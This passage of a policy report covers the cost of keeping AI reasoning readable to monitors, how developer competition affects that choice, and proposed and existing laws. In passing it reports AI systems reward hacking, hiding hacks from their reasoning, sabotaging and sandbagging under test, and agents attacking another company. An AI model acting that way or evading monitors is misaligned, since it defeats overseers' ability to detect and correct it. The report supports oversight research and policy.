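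Sometimes extra compute cannot make up for the lost capability, or the customer can't wait for the model to generate 60,000 tokens, and the developer has to accept a less capable product. Lost capability can be expressed as a delay. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a developer that needed 1.5 times as much compute as a rival would be about seven months behind. A developer that needed 10 times as much would be more than three years behind.

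Finally, running the monitors costs money. At $1 per million tokens, monitoring the smaller model's work would cost 6 cents and monitoring the larger model's would cost 1 cent. Checking the alarms could cost far more. If a person paid $60 an hour needed ten minutes to dismiss each of the roughly 5,400 false alarms in the earlier example of Astra's staff tasks, this would cost about $54,000, or a dollar per task. A second automated check could probably remove many of the false alarms, but the example suggests that a monitor's accuracy may affect a developer's budget more than the length of the text it reads.

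Developers can keep this last cost down. In tests on its own models, OpenAI found that extra reasoning time helped a monitor more when the monitor could read the model's chain of thought, so money spent on monitoring goes further with a readable model. Monitors also did better when the model was asked follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and they could read the reasoning behind its reply. A developer can ask these questions only in suspicious cases.

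### Swapping a large model for a smaller one

The worked example is based on a trade-off that OpenAI measured in the same study. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, applied reinforcement learning to all of them on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each at many levels of reasoning effort. It then compared the monitorability of models that scored equally well on standard tests in those subjects.

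A smaller model at higher reasoning effort could match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor, plausibly because a larger model does more computation per token and can do more of its thinking without writing it out. The smaller model needed more inference compute in total. A developer could instead use that extra compute to make the larger model reason for longer, which would give slightly better capability but less monitorability than the smaller model. The tax is therefore partly extra compute and partly lost capability, and OpenAI presents it as a set of curves instead of a single ratio.

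This is a real but limited measurement. OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model did not fit the pattern of the others. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, and the comparison did not include how long customers would have to wait. More importantly, all the models wrote out their reasoning. The study therefore measures the cost of choosing a more monitorable model from the current range, which a developer could do immediately, but not the cost of giving up latent reasoning.

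### What looping saves

The best controlled comparisons show that recurrent depth, or looping, saves much less computing power than press reports about Astra suggested. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, wrote that studies had shown looped models matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but did not name the studies. If those figures were right, a developer that avoided looping would need 2 to 10 times as much computing power to match a looped model.

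Looping a model's layers saves memory for weights but does not by itself save computation, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures. The open model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice for each token. It stores only 22 layers of weights, but it needs about as much computation as a model with 44 different layers and as large a cache, the store of intermediate results that a model keeps for earlier tokens. Looping lowers the compute bill only if a looped model learns more from the same amount of compute.

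*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other organisations, tested this by comparing looped and ordinary models with nearly the same compute per token, number of weights and cache size. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice. To offset the compute used by the extra passes, the researchers made the layers narrower, which reduced the number of weights. They restored the lost weights with a mixture-of-experts design, which stores many groups of weights but uses only a few for each token. They trained 32 models, the largest with 54 billion weights, and fitted curves relating each design's prediction error to its training compute.

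To reach the same error, the looped design needed 6.8% to 10.0% less training compute at the smaller of two budgets and 14.7% to 18.0% less at the larger, which was ten times the size. A developer that doesn't loop would therefore need about 1.07 to 1.22 times as much compute. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the 95% interval for the 18.0% figure runs from 8% to 28%. At ten times the larger budget, beyond the range of the experiments, the researchers project a saving of about 20%, with intervals that run from zero to about half in two of three cases. Leading developers train with far more compute than that, so the trend matters more to them than the measured savings. The looped models also did better on other benchmarks than their prediction error implied, especially on code, so a developer selling coding agents could give up more by not looping than these figures suggest.

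Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) found the opposite in models without the mixture-of-experts design. For *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, they trained 116 models that did the same amount of computation per token, though the looped ones used fewer distinct weights. Running a block of layers *r* times was worth only about *r*^0.46 separate blocks, so four passes were worth 1.9 blocks but took as much compute as four. A looped model with 410 million weights performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. In this setting, the ordinary design, which is more monitorable, also needs less compute to reach the same performance.

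The two results are compatible because Schwethelm and colleagues let the looped models have fewer weights, while *SMELT* restored the weights by adding experts. The training method also matters, since one known improvement to the connections between loops raised the exponent in the first study from 0.46 to 0.65. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls the controlled comparisons mixed and notes that evidence of savings that grow with scale comes from proprietary data and a proprietary architecture. Some of the larger claims may come from comparing looped models with ordinary ones that store several times as many weights, which provides little evidence about compute.

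Compute savings also depend on the baseline. Ruixiang Zhang (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, compared a looped model's final prediction with one from an earlier pass, which let the model run half as many loops without losing accuracy and reduced inference compute by 22.5% to 48.2%. These savings were measured against the same looped models at full depth, so they do not show that looped models use less compute than ordinary ones. The method also reduces the amount of unwritten computation, so it improves efficiency and monitorability together.

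The most efficient looped designs found so far are fairly shallow. In *SMELT*, two passes beat three or four, and the best small model ran 18 layers where the ordinary one ran 12, which would raise its opaque serial depth by roughly half. A limit of twice the depth of today's models would still allow developers to use these designs. Raschka doubts that looping does much to hide reasoning, since a looped model still writes out a chain of thought. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra uses looping, although OpenAI has not confirmed this, and credits Astra's performance mainly to better training methods and data.

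### What latent reasoning might save

The larger worry is full latent reasoning. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Yifan Zhang, 2026) describes a design in which the chain of hidden computation grows with every token, though the efficiency and reasoning gains "remain to be established". Raschka discusses an experiment with a milder version, in which a model with a billion weights received its own previous internal state along with each new word. The model solved mathematics problems with shorter written reasoning and no loss of accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after further training to follow instructions.

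There are guesses but no measurements of how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI matches people at most tasks. When Delaney and colleagues informally asked a varied group of technical AI safety people, the median guess was tenfold, with a very wide spread. People who work on AI safety are not necessarily the best forecasters of architectural efficiency, and a median leaves out a lot when answers differ this much. Still, the answers show that some people close to the problem take seriously the possibility that forgoing latent reasoning would lose far more efficiency than has yet been measured for looping.

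### What readable internals cost

A developer could also design a model so that people can understand its internals. In the clearest test so far, reported in November 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. The researchers could trace compact circuits that carried out simple tasks, but they estimated that these weight-sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal capability.

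Concept-based language models are a less complete approach. They pass their computation through a layer whose units correspond to concepts people can name, so a reader can see which concepts contributed to an output. Guide Labs, a start-up, released an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind, Steerling-8B, in February 2026, and reported performance in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That is encouraging, but other developers trained those models with different data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. A reader could also know which concepts contributed to each word without knowing the plan behind a long series of actions.

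Tools that read an ordinary model's internals avoid the cost of a special design, but building, checking and running the tools costs money.

| Choice | Implied tax | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model at higher effort (OpenAI) | No single ratio; more inference compute and slightly less capability | Measurement, one training run per model |
| No looping, mixture-of-experts models (*SMELT*) | 1.07 to 1.22, training compute only | Measurement, from fitted curves |
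| No looping, other models (Schwethelm and colleagues) | None | Measurement, at small scale |
| No looping (Kahn) | 2 to 10 | Press report of unnamed studies |
| No latent reasoning (Delaney and colleagues) | 10 | Median guess |
| Weight-sparse internals (OpenAI) | 100 to 1,000 | Researchers' estimate from small models |
| Concept-based internals (Guide Labs) | Unknown | No controlled comparison |

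The tax may also rise without any change in architecture because, as OpenAI found, better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. Suppose a model needs 5,000 tokens of reasoning for a task and its successor needs only 500. Monitors could read the first model's reasoning at no extra cost. To get as much text from the successor, the developer would have to pay for 4,500 tokens that the model does not need, and those tokens might not contain its real reasoning.

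### What a developer gains by staying monitorable

A developer recovers some of what it spends on monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI already uses chain-of-thought monitoring to detect reward hacking. Models that cheat on their training tasks make worse products, so detecting the cheating benefits the developer directly.

Readable reasoning can also limit the damage from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct what had happened. According to Hashim, many people have argued that better monitoring would have let OpenAI stop the attack much sooner.

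Customers may also prefer a supplier that can explain its model's behavior, although this benefit is weaker if they see only summaries and must trust the supplier about the rest. Opacity has a commercial advantage too, because, as Kahn points out, hidden reasoning makes it harder for rivals to distill a model (train a cheaper one on its outputs). But a developer can get much of that protection by withholding the reasoning from customers, as OpenAI does, while its own monitors still read it.

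These benefits to the developer are probably smaller than the benefits to everyone else. Better monitoring of OpenAI's agents would have protected Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI built them. The developer also bears the tax at first, even if it later passes it on to others. Even a developer with no competitors might therefore choose less monitorability than society would want.

### When two developers compete

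Competition makes the problem worse, and how much worse depends on the size of the tax. In a simple example, two developers would each spend $10 billion a year on compute with the cheapest design, so a tax of 1.1 costs each of them $1 billion. If both stay monitorable, each earns $10 billion in profit. A developer that switches to an opaque design saves the tax. If its rival stays monitorable, it can also undercut the rival and take business worth three times the tax.

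Switching also costs the developer $3 billion a year, because it loses the benefits of easier debugging and avoided accidents. If its rival stays monitorable and the switch becomes known, the developer loses another $3 billion because customers and officials can see that the opacity was avoidable. If both developers switch, neither loses the second $3 billion, since customers have no monitorable alternative. All these numbers are invented, but they produce the two situations that matter for policy.

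| Developer A | Developer B | Profits of A and B with a tax of 1.1 ($ billion) | Profits of A and B with a tax of 1.2 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitorable | Monitorable | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Monitorable | Opaque | 7 and 8 | 4 and 12 |
| Opaque | Monitorable | 8 and 7 | 12 and 4 |
| Opaque | Opaque | 8 and 8 | 9 and 9 |

With a tax of 1.1, a developer does best by matching its rival. If B is monitorable, A earns 10 by staying monitorable and 8 by switching to an opaque model. If B is opaque, A earns 7 by staying monitorable and 8 by switching. Economists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is sure the other will. A should stay monitorable unless it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be opaque.

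Credible disclosure is enough here because it assures each developer that the other is staying and exposes either one if it switches. Without disclosure, A could switch in secret and avoid the $3 billion penalty, earning $11 billion instead of $8 billion. That is more than the $10 billion it earns by staying, so the cooperation would break down.

With a tax of 1.2, disclosure no longer works. By switching to an opaque model, A earns 12 instead of 10 if B stays monitorable, and 9 instead of 4 if B is opaque, so A switches whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 9 when they could have had 10, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer would gain from a rule that bound them both, but neither could credibly promise to stay monitorable. A fine of more than $2 billion, certain to be imposed on the first to switch, would keep both monitorable if each expected the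 other to comply.

The size of the tax determines which game the developers play. With these numbers, a tax below 1.075 leaves each developer better off monitorable whatever its rival does. Between 1.075 and 1.15 they play an assurance game, which becomes more fragile as the tax rises. At 1.14, A would switch to being opaque if it thought there was more than about a 13% chance that B was opaque. From 1.15 to 1.3 they face a prisoner's dilemma. Above 1.3, both developers earn more if both are opaque, so neither would want a rule requiring monitorability, even one that bound its rival. A government would then have to impose the rule for everyone else's benefit.

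The savings measured in *SMELT* range from just below the first of these boundaries to the middle of the prisoner's dilemma region. This suggests that a modest tax can be enough to make disclosure fail if customers switch easily on price. It does not show that the industry has reached that point, because real boundaries will be different and training is only part of a developer's compute. If latent reasoning brought a tenfold saving, reputation and easier debugging would be very unlikely to outweigh it. One of the informal survey's writers guessed that coordination might fail once the saving exceeded about threefold.

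The public argument over Astra resembled an assurance game. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might follow and extend its precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, warned that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might", and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki said he was making his own statement, which Raschka quotes, to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". That fear makes sense only if developers respond to what they believe their rivals are doing, so a false belief could start the race as easily as a true one.

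The more competitors a developer has, the harder it is to be sure that none is secretly opaque. If each of five rivals has a 10% chance of being opaque, the chance that at least one is opaque is 41%. Delay also makes it more expensive to switch to a monitorable model. Redwood Research observes that a company can stop work on an insufficiently monitorable architecture more cheaply early in its research. Once it has trained a large opaque model, going back means paying for a replacement as well as the monitorability tax. A disclosure rule that covered only released models would therefore apply when the developer had the most to lose by changing course.

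### The risk of a sudden release

A rule that worked for a few years and then collapsed might be worse than no rule. While it was in force, developers would keep buying chips and improving the permitted designs, and researchers might find much more efficient opaque ones. If the rule then failed, perhaps because a foreign competitor ignored it or a new government repealed it, companies could immediately apply all their compute to the forbidden designs. Capability could jump just as monitors lost the ability to follow the models' reasoning.

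The size of the jump depends on how large the tax is when the rule collapses. If efficiency normally doubled every year, lifting a ban would release about three and a half months of progress at a tax of 1.22, and more than three years' worth at a tax of 10. The objection is therefore weak against limits on looping, given the savings measured so far, but serious against a long ban on latent reasoning if that turns out to be as efficient as some people expect. A larger tax also gives developers more reason to break the rule or push for its repeal, so the rules that would be most dangerous to lift are also the most likely to collapse.

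Developers probably couldn't get the whole gain immediately. If the rule had also discouraged large experiments with opaque designs, they would need time to make those designs work at scale. But small experiments are hard to prevent, and developers could use them to do much of that work in advance.

A regulator would have to weigh this risk against the value of the extra years. During that time, developers could do their most sensitive work, including safety research, with models whose reasoning people can still read, and learn more about how such models go wrong. Researchers could build monitors for internals, which Delaney and colleagues recommend in case efforts to preserve the current architectures fail. A regulator could also reduce the risk by planning how the rule would end. For instance, a cap on opaque serial depth could rise in small steps as monitors for internals improved, so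 that developers would not get a tenfold gain all at once.

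## What regulators could require, and what the law requires now

Researchers and company staff have written most of the detailed proposals for protecting monitorability, usually as voluntary commitments for developers. A government could turn nearly all of them into law, as disclosure rules, design rules or performance standards. Current law requires little of this. California and New York have laws that regulate the same developers but don't mention monitorability. The European Union comes closest, with a voluntary code that gives some outsiders access to models' reasoning.

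### Disclosure: Redwood Research's proposal

Redwood Research published the fullest proposal for a disclosure rule a week after OpenAI released Astra. Redwood asked companies to report on their architectures, share their evidence about monitorability, and publish a policy on designs that might reduce it.

The architecture reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company never releases. The company would publish the rough distribution of these models' opaque serial depth, which is the limit on how much serial computation a model can do without a readable step. Ideally, it would also give the highest figure among models in real use and the figure for the models its staff use most. Redwood chose this measure partly because it reveals little to rivals. If a company reported that a model had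 three times the depth of a certain open model, a rival would learn that the company had added serial computation, but not how.

Depth reveals little about how AI agents communicate, because they could share stored internal activity, which people can't read, with only a small increase in depth. Redwood therefore also wants companies to describe in general terms how their agents communicate and whether any shared memory consists of unreadable numbers.

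A company that would rather not report depth could compare a model's scores with and without written reasoning on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose that in past models, a one-point gain with written reasoning usually came with a one-point gain without it. If a new architecture added 4 points with written reasoning and 10 without, the company would have good reason to suspect that the architecture had moved reasoning out of the text.

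For the second part, companies would share what they know about how monitorability varies with architecture and training method, perhaps every six months and whenever a new method greatly increased depth. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings without trade secrets. Davies and Bearman ask only for four indicators and outside access to models' reasoning.

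The policy document would state which architectures the company considers a threat to monitorability, what evidence would persuade it that one was safe, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. The company would also disclose roughly how much research compute and how many researchers it devotes to these architectures. This disclosure may be the most useful part for rivals deciding whether to keep their own models monitorable, because they would learn of a change in the company's direction before it led to a product.

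None of this limits what a company can build. A developer could announce that it would give up any amount of monitorability for a 1% gain in performance and still comply fully. But limits are hard to write without the evidence that disclosure would produce. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that discussion of "verifying" and "auditing" is ahead of the science, since companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly check. On that view, a disclosure rule should come first even if its supporters ultimately want something stricter.

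### Design: commitments about architecture

The simplest design rule is a promise not to train models that reason latently rather than in text, or, as one participant in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* put it, "do not train neuralese models". Another participant thought legislators could precisely define the worst designs as those whose unwritten serial computation can grow without limit while the model runs. This participant saw about a 25% chance that such designs would become a problem, but thought the danger could increase quickly if they did.

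The industry already has a weak version of this rule in the Frontier Model Forum's preference for architectures that need written reasoning. The Forum suggests that a developer might turn down a small gain in capability that made reasoning much less legible, but it accepts that other considerations may override the preference. A developer could therefore abandon written reasoning for a large gain in efficiency and still claim to have followed the norm.

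OpenAI appears to have set a limit of its own. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI researchers said they had restricted looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If so, a legal limit on depth would require OpenAI to do publicly, and at a level it did not choose, something it already does privately.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind would make written reasoning the default. Their essay for the company's DeepMind Institute, *The case for reasoning transparency*, argues that developers must strive to keep reasoning readable, and that those who don't should bear the burden of proof. A law based on this would let a developer use latent reasoning only if it first showed that its monitors worked about as well without the text.

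The burden of proof could matter more than the wording of the limit. Current estimates of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning are so imprecise that they would often leave it unclear whether a new design was safe. The developer could therefore usually go ahead if the regulator had to prove the design dangerous, but usually could not if the developer had to prove it safe.

### Performance: testing the company's own monitoring

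Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, opened the discussion of a neuralese ban by proposing a test of results instead. In Hubinger's view, the risk reports in which developers explain why their models are safe to use rely mainly on the argument that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught, and that argument depends heavily on monitors reading the models' reasoning. Hubinger thinks latent reasoning and training on the reasoning text are bad almost entirely because they could make that argument false.

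Under the proposed rule, a company could use a model internally only if testers who did their best to bring out its abilities could not get it to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. The monitor would be about as capable as the model and could use any interpretability tools the company uses in practice. The test would measure the model's ability to evade the monitor, not its tendency to try. If the model evaded the monitor, the company could improve its monitoring or reverse the change that had made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger would begin with a joint statement by the companies, or a transparency measure, before any full ban.

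Applying the rule to internal use would fill a serious gap. O'Keefe and Winter describe the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July as internal to OpenAI, so a rule that took effect only at public release could have come too late to affect them.

Pachocki's call for mandated safety bars also suggests a performance standard. Pachocki wants companies' voluntary frameworks, which set conditions for building more dangerous models, to become binding and to be enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. The essay doesn't specify a test or a passing score. Hubinger's proposal could supply the test, but the passing score would still depend on how many successful sabotage attempts a regulator would tolerate.

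### Procurement and treaties

Delaney and colleagues (September 2025) focused more on who could get developers to follow a rule than on what the rule should say. They suggested that voluntary agreements might be enough if the monitorability tax is small. If it's larger, governments could regulate, use their buying power or negotiate a treaty.

*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by a co-author of that report, gives the example of a government that buys only AI models above a certain level of monitorability. This requires no general law, but the incentive is limited by how much the government buys. A developer that earns $300 million a year in profit from government contracts, but would save $1 billion by switching to an opaque design, would do better to give up the contracts. It could also keep an older, monitorable model for officials while using an opaque one for its own research,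 where the risk may be greater. Procurement would work better alongside a rule, or while monitorable designs cost little more than opaque ones.

A treaty becomes relevant if governments fear that developers will move abroad, or that foreign rivals will overtake those who stay. The same co-author thinks an agreement would be difficult but possible if the United States and China both concluded that monitoring was key to safety. Building the means to check compliance takes time, so Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start now, whatever the tax turns out to be.

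| Proposal | Kind of rule | What it would bind | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Disclosure | Reports on architecture, evidence and company policy | Throughout development |
| Commitment against latent reasoning | Design | The architectures a developer trains | Before training |
| Shah and Dragan | Design, with an exception for proven alternatives | Departures from written reasoning | Before a developer relies on the new design |
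| Hubinger | Performance | Internal use of models that can defeat the company's monitoring | After training |
| Procurement (Delaney and colleagues) | Usually performance | Models sold to governments | At purchase |
| Treaty (Delaney and colleagues) | Any of these | Governments, and through them their developers | Once countries agree |

### Should a rule target designs or results?

An advantage of Hubinger's standard is that it doesn't prescribe a method. Some researchers think that supervising a model's reasoning will make it easier to monitor, and others expect interpretability tools to make latent reasoning safe. Under a performance standard, both groups could try to prove they are right. The standard would also still work if written reasoning stopped being useful for monitoring for some other reason, because companies would have to find another way to catch sabotage.

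Neutrality has a drawback, however, because the company learns whether its model passes only after paying to train it. If a $1 billion training run produces a model that defeats the monitors, the company can write off much of that money or look for a reason to discount the test. A critic in the same discussion expected this dispute to recur with every model. The staff who had worked on the model would want to use it, and could argue that the testers had pushed it unfairly hard or that the test didn't resemble real use. The critic also thought companies would settle for a bit of extra training to "fix" monitorability rather than reverse an architectural change, which would mean training the model again.

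Hubinger replied that it is easier to get a new design removed from the next model once there is clear evidence of harm than to stop it before any evidence exists. That seems right, and regulators would also find it easier to defend a restriction based on a measured loss than on a prediction. But the evidence may take several generations of models to appear, because a latent design might not make the first model much worse. It might only increase how quickly later models learn to reason without writing.

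An invented example shows how hard that would be to detect. Suppose today's models can do 10 minutes' worth of work without written reasoning, and that this grows by half in each generation with the ordinary design but doubles with the latent design. After one generation the figures are 15 and 20 minutes, too close for present tests to separate reliably. After four generations they are about 51 and 160 minutes. By then the company would have built its hardware, software and research around the latent design, so a regulator would be asking it to abandon four generations of work.

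The standard also covers only the kinds of misbehavior included in the test. OpenAI's monitors caught almost all of Astra's sabotage but did badly at detecting deliberate underperformance, so a model might pass a standard that covered only sabotage but fail a broader one. Written reasoning can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, a benefit that a score on a fixed list doesn't measure.

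Developers may release a model before a relevant test exists. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. Google DeepMind reports that its newer Gemini 4 Argon has no more of this control than 3.1 Pro, but that is less reassuring than it sounds because 3.1 Pro has so much.

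A design rule avoids much of this. An inspector could apply a limit on opaque serial depth at the planning stage, before the developer had a billion dollars or a year's work to protect. The inspector would not need to predict how the model might misbehave. Deciding early also gives researchers more time to develop tools for reading the model's internals.

A badly drafted design rule could forbid designs that do little harm. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that Astra's recurrence does not build up an unlimited hidden state over a long task, and that repeating the layers presumably stops helping after a certain number of passes. A ban on all recurrence would treat Astra the same as a model that could reason silently for hours. A limit on depth would distinguish them but would not settle the case of DiffusionGemma, because its depth depends on whether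 its drafts count as readable. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* reports that researchers now understand some of the model's methods but still find it less transparent than a comparable ordinary model. A regulator could reasonably decide DiffusionGemma's case either way.

The more serious objection is that a limit on architecture would not address most of the decline in monitorability that OpenAI has seen so far. Pachocki attributes the decline to supervised communication, models' greater control over their reasoning and better pretraining, not to architecture. He has an interest in this explanation, since critics were blaming OpenAI's architecture at the time. But evidence from another company also shows that training alone can reduce monitorability.

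Cheng quotes an analysis from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google DeepMind examined a small training run, separate from its products, that had put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. A limit on depth would have had no effect on this increase, but a design rule against grading the reasoning text could have prevented it, which is a good argument for including training practices in any design rule.

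Even that broader rule would not address the effects of better pretraining. A performance standard has an advantage here because it would require monitoring to keep up. As one participant observed, Hubinger's standard would act partly as a cap on capability, but a company could raise the cap by improving its monitors.

The two rules therefore suit different dangers. A limit on architecture could stop a developer from making a large and expensive move to latent reasoning, while a test of results could catch gradual losses of monitorability within the permitted designs. Hubinger's critic suggested adopting both, partly because an architecture limit would leave fewer disputes for the test to resolve. The critic was also interested in a milder version, in which companies would disclose the results for models they use internally without having to reach a given score, and a third party would confirm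 the methods and the unredacted results. Companies could then include tests that provide useful evidence but are too unreliable to decide whether a model may be used.

It's less clear that a government should adopt both as binding limits at once. The case for a binding performance standard depends on the performance tests being accurate, unlike the case for an early limit on unlimited latent reasoning. Another participant in the discussion asked how companies could still rely on their monitoring after the summer's failures. Those failures don't refute Hubinger's proposal, which is meant to expose weak monitoring, but they do suggest that a regulator should not accept a company's own judgment that it has passed.

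### What state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law doesn't require them to make their models monitorable or to disclose how monitorable their models are.

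Two provisions relate indirectly to monitorability. The framework must explain how the developer manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. A developer could meet this duty by describing its chain-of-thought monitoring or a different safeguard. The developer must also report certain critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Such deception must be reported only if it occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

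Developers can report deception under the second provision only if they notice it, so a less monitorable model could lead to fewer reports and a better-looking record. The law does not require developers to remain able to notice deception.

SB 53 could still make voluntary promises more binding. A company that wrote a limit on opaque serial depth into its framework would have to follow that limit. It could change the framework later, but it would have to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. OpenAI's promise to avoid further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" would gain some legal force if the company stated that limit as a number in its framework. But the law lets companies redact trade secrets, so readers might not see enough of the architecture to judge whether the company had followed the limit.

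As amended in 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, with reports generally due within 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Neither law requires developers to make their models monitorable or to disclose how monitorable they are.

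Illinois has also enacted a frontier safety law, but its bearing on monitorability is unclear. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), issued by sponsors of this law and the other two, describes the three as the strongest state laws of their kind. It doesn't mention monitorability or set out what each law requires. The sponsors evidently don't think their laws are enough. They expect AI to move faster than governments, so they asked the leading developers to negotiate a framework, verifiable by third parties, for pacing AI development. Such a framework could easily include a shared limit on latent reasoning, but the sponsors left its terms to the companies.

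### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't require monitorability either, but unlike the American state laws, it gives regulators a right to information about a model's design. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the model's architecture, its training methods and the reasons for key design choices, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The AI Office can therefore find out whether a model on the European market uses recurrent depth. The documentation is not public, so it would do little to reassure rival developers or outside researchers.

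The Act also requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Providers could use monitorability tests as part of this work, but the Act does not require them.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Its safety chapter lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one of the emerging safeguards a company might use. It also commits signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market and, where available, those models' chains of thought. Models that are about as safe as, or safer than, ones already assessed are exempt.

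This comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring monitorability, but it is still far from doing so. Evaluators get access to whatever reasoning exists, but the company doesn't have to make that reasoning informative or ensure that there is any. A model that did all its reasoning latently would have no chain of thought to share. The code also requires the company to send the AI Office a report describing each model's architecture in general terms and how it differs from the company's earlier models, so a move to latent reasoning should at least appear there.

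The European rules also apply mainly to models that companies put on the market. Redwood's proposal would cover unreleased prototypes, and Hubinger's would apply once a company's own staff began using a model. California's law covers internal use, but it requires companies only to describe how they manage the risk.

### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires monitorability. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them and, if asked, hand over the code, weights, and details of architecture and training. The department could therefore examine monitorability in depth, but the bill does not require models to be monitorable.

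Blumenthal nevertheless connected the bill to monitorability after Astra's release. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal (2026) asked what the company had done to assess whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight of its agents. He also asked why OpenAI had released a less monitorable model only weeks after disclosing that its agents had attacked another company, and argued that the episode showed the need for the bill's mandatory independent audits. Under current law a senator can only request an explanation, but the bill would give officials a right to the technical details.

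A second measure was still under negotiation in the Senate in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing them. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks, and no text had yet been made public.

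A duty of care could eventually protect monitorability even if the law didn't mention it. If a model caused a disaster, a court might ask whether a careful developer would have chosen a design that its own staff couldn't monitor. Industry norms such as the Frontier Model Forum's might serve as evidence of reasonable care. But courts would take years to settle this, and the negotiators seemed to have other dangers in mind. Cruz said the aim was to deal with catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

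The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further in restricting AI development, but its summary includes no duty to keep models monitorable. According to that summary, by Sanders and Casar (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), the bill would outlaw systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would watch frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of development and use. It might find that it needed readable models to do this well, and could perhaps require them in its rules.

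The bill had not become law by December 2026. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). Any federal bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| Law or bill | Requires monitorability? | Requires its disclosure? | Status in December 2026 |
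|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois frontier law | Unclear | Unclear | Enacted |
| EU AI Act | No | Not by name; regulators can request details of architecture | In force |
| EU code of practice | No | Partly; evaluators get access to chains of thought where available | In use, voluntary |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No | Not by name; officials could request technical details | Introduced in 2025; lapses on January 3 if not passed |
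| Senate draft | No known provision | No known provision | No text published as of mid-September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not in its official summary | Not in its official summary | Not law; lapses on January 3 if not passed |

The Senate draft could also reduce the little protection that exists, because it would override state AI laws. If Congress passed it without a federal disclosure duty, developers might no longer be legally required to follow the frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, including any promises about monitorability.

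## Whether developers would disclose without being made to

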